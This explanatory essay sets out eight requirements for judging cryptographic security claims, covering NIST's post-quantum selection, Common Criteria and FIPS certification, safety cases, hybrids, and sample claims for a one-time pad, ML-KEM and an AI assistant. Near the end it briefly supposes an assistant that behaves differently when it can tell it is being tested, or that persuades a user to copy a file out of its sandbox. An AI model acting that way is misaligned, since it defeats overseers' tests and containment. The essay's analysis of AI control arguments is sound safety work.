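Buyers who can't check a proof themselves can still ask the seller for everything that should come with it. The eight requirements below come from cryptography, and each is hard to judge until the seller has met the earlier ones. For example, a probability of success means little until somebody has defined success.

1. The design is public. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, argued that a cipher's security must lie only in its key, as Petitcolas explains in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*. Designers can follow this rule by making Shannon's assumption about the enemy, but buyers need the method in print, because otherwise only the seller's staff can look for mistakes in it.
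2. The claim comes with a precise definition of security, an explicit assumption and a rigorous proof. Katz and Lindell treat these as the principles of modern cryptography. Without a definition, people can't even agree on whether an attack succeeded, as happened with Bitfi's wallet.
3. The seller lists what the attacker may see, do and spend. Buyers can then compare the list with the way they will use the product. A payment card often passes through strangers' hands, so a model that ignores its use of electricity doesn't suit it.
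4. The bound has numbers in it, for the key lengths in the actual product and with the reduction's losses taken off. The theorem about Blum-Blum-Shub was true but gave no protection at the size people chose.
5. Somebody other than the author has checked the proof. A program can do the checking, but a person still has to read the theorem. Reviewers who went looking for VIPER's proof found that most of it didn't exist.
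6. There is evidence that the product matches the model, such as a proof about its code and tests of whatever that proof leaves out.
7. Capable people, and now AI systems, have attacked the design for years and published what they found. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI calls this best practice, since "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".
8. There is a plan for failure. A hardness assumption may turn out to be false, so users need to know what they would switch to and how long the switch would take.

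Bluetooth devices didn't match the model in their security proof. When two devices pair, they agree on a key and each displays a six-digit number. The owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this procedure was secure. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann published an attack that worked on every Bluetooth implementation and gave an outsider the key in about a quarter of pairings. Koblitz and Menezes explain that the proof described a slightly different procedure, in which the six-digit number depended on everything in the devices' key messages. In real devices it depended on only half, so comparing the numbers couldn't reveal changes to the other half.

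The number of bits of security a system has depends on how the difficulty of an attack is measured. NIST intends ML-KEM-768, the middle version of its lattice standard, to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 192-bit key. *GAUGE* (Gupta and Rana, 2026) puts the best known attack at about 2^186 steps, which is 6 bits short of that target. But the attack also needs about 2^132 units of memory, while a search for an AES key needs almost none. If difficulty is measured as steps multiplied by memory, ML-KEM-768 has 318 bits of security, 126 more than AES-192. Both measures have published defenders, so a seller who quotes bits of security should say which one the figure uses.

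### How NIST chose its standards

NIST's search for quantum-resistant cryptography applied most of these requirements in public. Alagic, Apon and colleagues (2022), in *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, and Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025), in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, record how the field narrowed:

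| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | Accepted 69 of 82 entries |
| January 2019 | Kept 26 |
| July 2020 | Kept 15: seven finalists and eight alternates |
| July 2022 | Chose four for standards and kept four others for further study |
| March 2025 | Chose one of those four, HQC |

NIST posted the designs online for anyone to attack. It set the security definitions so that designers couldn't pick easy ones. For general-purpose encryption, it chose a definition that assumes the stronger kind of attacker, who can get other ciphertexts decrypted. Designers had to state how hard each version was to break, using five categories based on the computing resources needed to attack AES and NIST's standard hash functions.

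NIST encouraged designers to provide security proofs but didn't require them, and it relied more on attempts to break the algorithms. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum cryptography project, said in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration as Google phases out* (Johnson, 2026) that every round of evaluation had removed at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws. Rainbow and SIKE were among the algorithms removed.

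NIST also dropped designs that nobody had broken. FrodoKEM uses unstructured lattices, which looked stronger after November's results, but NIST stopped considering it in 2022 because the remaining alternatives performed better. Germany's security agency, the BSI, kept recommending it to cautious users. NIST's choice was reasonable for a standard that every phone and website has to run, but a buyer shouldn't read it as a ranking by security alone.

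A second competition, for additional signature schemes, is still running. In May 2026 NIST kept nine candidates (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026, *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature*). One of them, HAWK, had just come through 18 months of public cryptanalysis. Keyfactor, a security company, reports that an attack found mostly by AI then effectively halved HAWK's secret key, and its designers withdrew the scheme.

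When NIST selects an algorithm, it certifies only the algorithm and not the programs that use it. The text of the standard can also contain mistakes. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) has carried a notice since November 2025 about an issue that a future revision will correct.

### What a certificate covers

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products, has seven levels of assurance. For the highest, EAL7, developers must write a formal specification and a formal design and prove that the two agree. Evaluators also examine the code and try to break the product, but EAL7 doesn't require a proof about the code. seL4's developers went further by providing one. Products that reach EAL7 tend to be very simple, such as data diodes, which let data through in only one direction.

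At every level, evaluators judge the product against a document called the security target, which lists its security features and the conditions in which they should work. Windows 2000 received a certificate at the fourth level in 2002. Its evaluation assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, and might at most make casual attempts to get around the security. A customer who connected the system to the internet was outside those conditions.

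The Common Criteria also leaves the strength of cryptographic algorithms to others, and national agencies set their own rules for it. According to *PQC Dialogue with Government Stakeholders*, notes from early 2025, the BSI recommends combining lattice methods with other methods, and European certification will probably require it.

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the chips or software that hold keys and encrypt data. Laboratories check that a module uses algorithms NIST has approved, computes them correctly and tests itself for faults. The standard has four levels of physical protection, and at the highest, a module must erase its keys if someone breaches its casing. The certificate doesn't cover the application that uses the module, and that application might write the secret key to a log file.

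Validation also can't be better than the list of approved algorithms. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual EC. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept secret information that let them predict its output. NIST didn't withdraw it until 2014, and until then a module that used it correctly could pass validation.

Certification by a few evaluators is a poor substitute for a public design. In 2017 researchers found that Infineon chips generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern, which made many of the keys far easier to break than their length suggested. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with such chips. Evaluators had certified the affected products under both the Common Criteria and the previous version of the FIPS standard. Infineon hadn't published its method of choosing keys, so the researchers discovered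 the pattern by studying keys the chips had produced.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case, and a regulator challenges it. A safety case can combine a proof about software with tests of the hardware and plans for training staff, so it can address the parts of a working system that a theorem doesn't cover.

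A safety case doesn't cover hazards its authors failed to look for. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was already safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards they identified unresolved.

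In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sorted safety cases for advanced AI into four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Arguments about inability and control are the most like security proofs, because they are meant to hold even if the system tries to do harm. An argument from trustworthiness has to establish what the system will try to do, which nobody has defined precisely.

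### Hybrids and replaceable algorithms

After the lattice results of November 2026, CIRG recommended that anyone adopting the NIST standards choose the highest security level each application can support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and design systems so that they can replace any one scheme quickly.

Such a combination is called a hybrid. In a hybrid key agreement, two computers run two methods, such as elliptic-curve key exchange and ML-KEM, and hash the secrets from both into one key. An attacker who recovers only one secret lacks part of the input, so the final key still looks random. In a hybrid signature scheme, the recipient accepts a message only if both signatures are valid, so a forger must forge both.

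A well-designed hybrid is therefore at least as hard to break as its stronger component. If 256-bit elliptic curves are broken, a hybrid of such a curve with ML-KEM will be as strong as ML-KEM alone. If ML-KEM is broken instead, the curve will still protect the key, but not against a large quantum computer. In a hybrid of ML-KEM and HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, both parts are designed to resist quantum computers, so one such part would remain if the other were broken.

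An attacker who stores encrypted messages can read them once both parts are broken, even if the second is broken twenty years after the first.

Gupta and Rana estimate that a hybrid of ML-KEM-768 and a popular elliptic curve makes a break twenty times less likely and adds 2.3 kilobytes to each connection. The factor of twenty depends on guesses about future discoveries, but the amount of extra data is known and small. However, Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* that a hybrid can be harder to analyse than either part alone. It also needs more code, and a bug in either part might expose the secrets of both.

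Replacing an algorithm is usually slow. NIST standardised AES in 2001, but didn't fully disallow its predecessor, Triple DES, until 2024. Researchers showed in 2005 that the hash function SHA-1 was weaker than intended, and NIST now wants it phased out by the end of 2030. Barker and colleagues blame designers who assumed that an algorithm would last as long as the system around it, and customers who needed new equipment to keep working with old.

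A plan for replacement begins with a list of where each algorithm is in use. According to Otto, the NSA asked organisations for such a list in December and told them to identify equipment they can't update. Software also needs a way to agree on which algorithm to use. But if two computers support both an old and a new algorithm, an attacker who can alter their first messages may trick them into choosing the old one. Designers have to protect that negotiation, and operators eventually have to switch off the old algorithm, even if some customers can no longer connect.

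Replacement protects only future messages, so data that must stay secret for decades needs a hybrid from the start.

### Three claims, put to the test

Koblitz and Menezes add a final stage to every security proof, in which someone turns the theorem into an assurance for users that matches the theorem exactly. Advertisers usually get this stage wrong, and the requirements can help them write a more accurate assurance.

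Suppose a company sells a pair of devices filled with random key for a one-time pad and advertises them as unbreakable. The design is public, the security definition is perfect secrecy, and Shannon's proof needs no hardness assumption. The company must still show that the devices match the proof's model, and the hardest part is showing that the key is random.

Suppose each key bit is 1 with a probability of 50.1% instead of 50%. A test of 10,000 bits would probably miss this. But an attacker in the encryption game could choose one message of a million zeros and another of a million ones. The ciphertext then contains about 501,000 ones in the first case and 499,000 in the second, with a typical variation of 500, so counting them gives the right answer about 97.7% of the time. The attacker's advantage is about 0.95, although Shannon's theorem puts it at 0. This is less alarming than it sounds,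 because the ciphertext of a million-bit message can reveal at most about three bits of information on average. Still, the company can't promise that the ciphertext reveals nothing unless it has good evidence about its generator. The strongest sentence it can write is:

> If the key is perfectly random, nobody else obtains a copy, and the devices never reuse any part of it, then even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns nothing from the encrypted messages except their timing and length.

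To add protection against forgery, the company would need one-time authentication and a number for the forger's chance.

ML-KEM meets more of the requirements than almost any other system. Its design, definition and assumption are public. In 2024 José Bacelar Almeida and colleagues published a machine-checked security proof and connected it to working code. CRYPTREC (2026), a Japanese programme that evaluates cryptography for government use, published an assessment of ML-KEM's proofs, its side channels and the computation needed to attack it. People have attacked the underlying design since 2017, and AI labs have now used their models to attack it too. NIST (2026) reviewed Anthropic's results and said on December 3 that it "remains confident" in its standards.

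There are still gaps. The proof treats hash functions as random oracles. Against quantum attackers, the original reduction loses so much that the designers considered it only an asymptotic indication of security. Other programs that run ML-KEM may leak. In late 2023 researchers found that many implementations of its predecessor, Kyber, took slightly different amounts of time depending on the secret key. And nobody has proved that the lattice problem is hard. Alagic, Dang and Moody therefore write in their summary of the standard that ML-KEM "is believed to be secure", which is a fair description. A more detailed version would be:

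> Breaking ML-KEM-768 on ordinary computers takes about 2^186 steps if the lattice problem it relies on is as hard as the best published attacks suggest, its hash functions behave like random oracles, and the software and hardware leak nothing. No feasible quantum attack was publicly known in December 2026.

The third claim is that an AI assistant is "provably safe". This fails at the definition, because nobody has stated precisely what "safe" means for a system that can discuss anything. The buyer should ask which theorem the company has proved. Suppose the answer is that the assistant's programs run in a separate compartment on seL4, in a configuration the proofs cover. Suppose the company has also examined a random sample of 30,000 conversations from the past month and found no harmful answers. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the chance of finding none would be

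(1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 5%

The company can then write:

> Under seL4's published assumptions, no program the assistant runs can use the kernel to change memory outside its own compartment. We can also say with 95% confidence that our reviewers would have judged fewer than 1 in 10,000 of last month's conversations harmful.

At a million conversations a day, that rate would still allow nearly 100 harmful ones. The sample also sets no limit on next month's rate, because somebody may find a new way to provoke harmful answers by then. If the company had used staged tests instead of real conversations, it would also have to assume that the assistant behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested. To support a stronger claim, the company would need the kind of world model and specification that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed.

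The company's statement contains neither "safe" nor "any intelligence". The theorem about memory holds against a very intelligent program that stays within seL4's assumptions, but it doesn't stop the assistant from persuading a user to copy a file out of the compartment.

### Whether the requirements are too strict

One could reasonably object that almost nothing meets all eight requirements. AES has no proof that reduces its security to a simpler problem, yet banks and governments rely on it. A new design can't have survived years of attack, and if nobody used new designs, few people would try to attack them. Waiting can also be dangerous. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the lattice standards despite the new results, because a far smaller quantum computer would break the older systems.

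This is a good argument for using some things that fall short, but the requirements apply to claims of proven protection, and a seller who can't meet them can make a weaker claim. The designers of AES never needed to call it provably secure. They can say that the best published attack on the full cipher is barely faster than trying every key, and that experts have been looking for a better one since 1998. The designer of a six-month-old cipher can say that nobody has broken it yet, name the people who tried, and suggest using it in a hybrid with an older one. Customers then get whatever protection the new cipher adds without depending on it.

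A seller who makes the weaker claim may lose business, because a customer comparing "unbreakable" with "no known attack after six months" may well choose the first. Honest sellers therefore need customers who ask for evidence, and large buyers are in the best position to do so. From January 1, the US government will require quantum-resistant algorithms in new equipment for its national security systems. It could just as easily require suppliers to state their assumptions, the attacker's resources and how much computation the best known attack needs. Individuals can't set such terms, but they can ask what the attacker is assumed to be unable to do, and be suspicious if the seller says there is no such limit.
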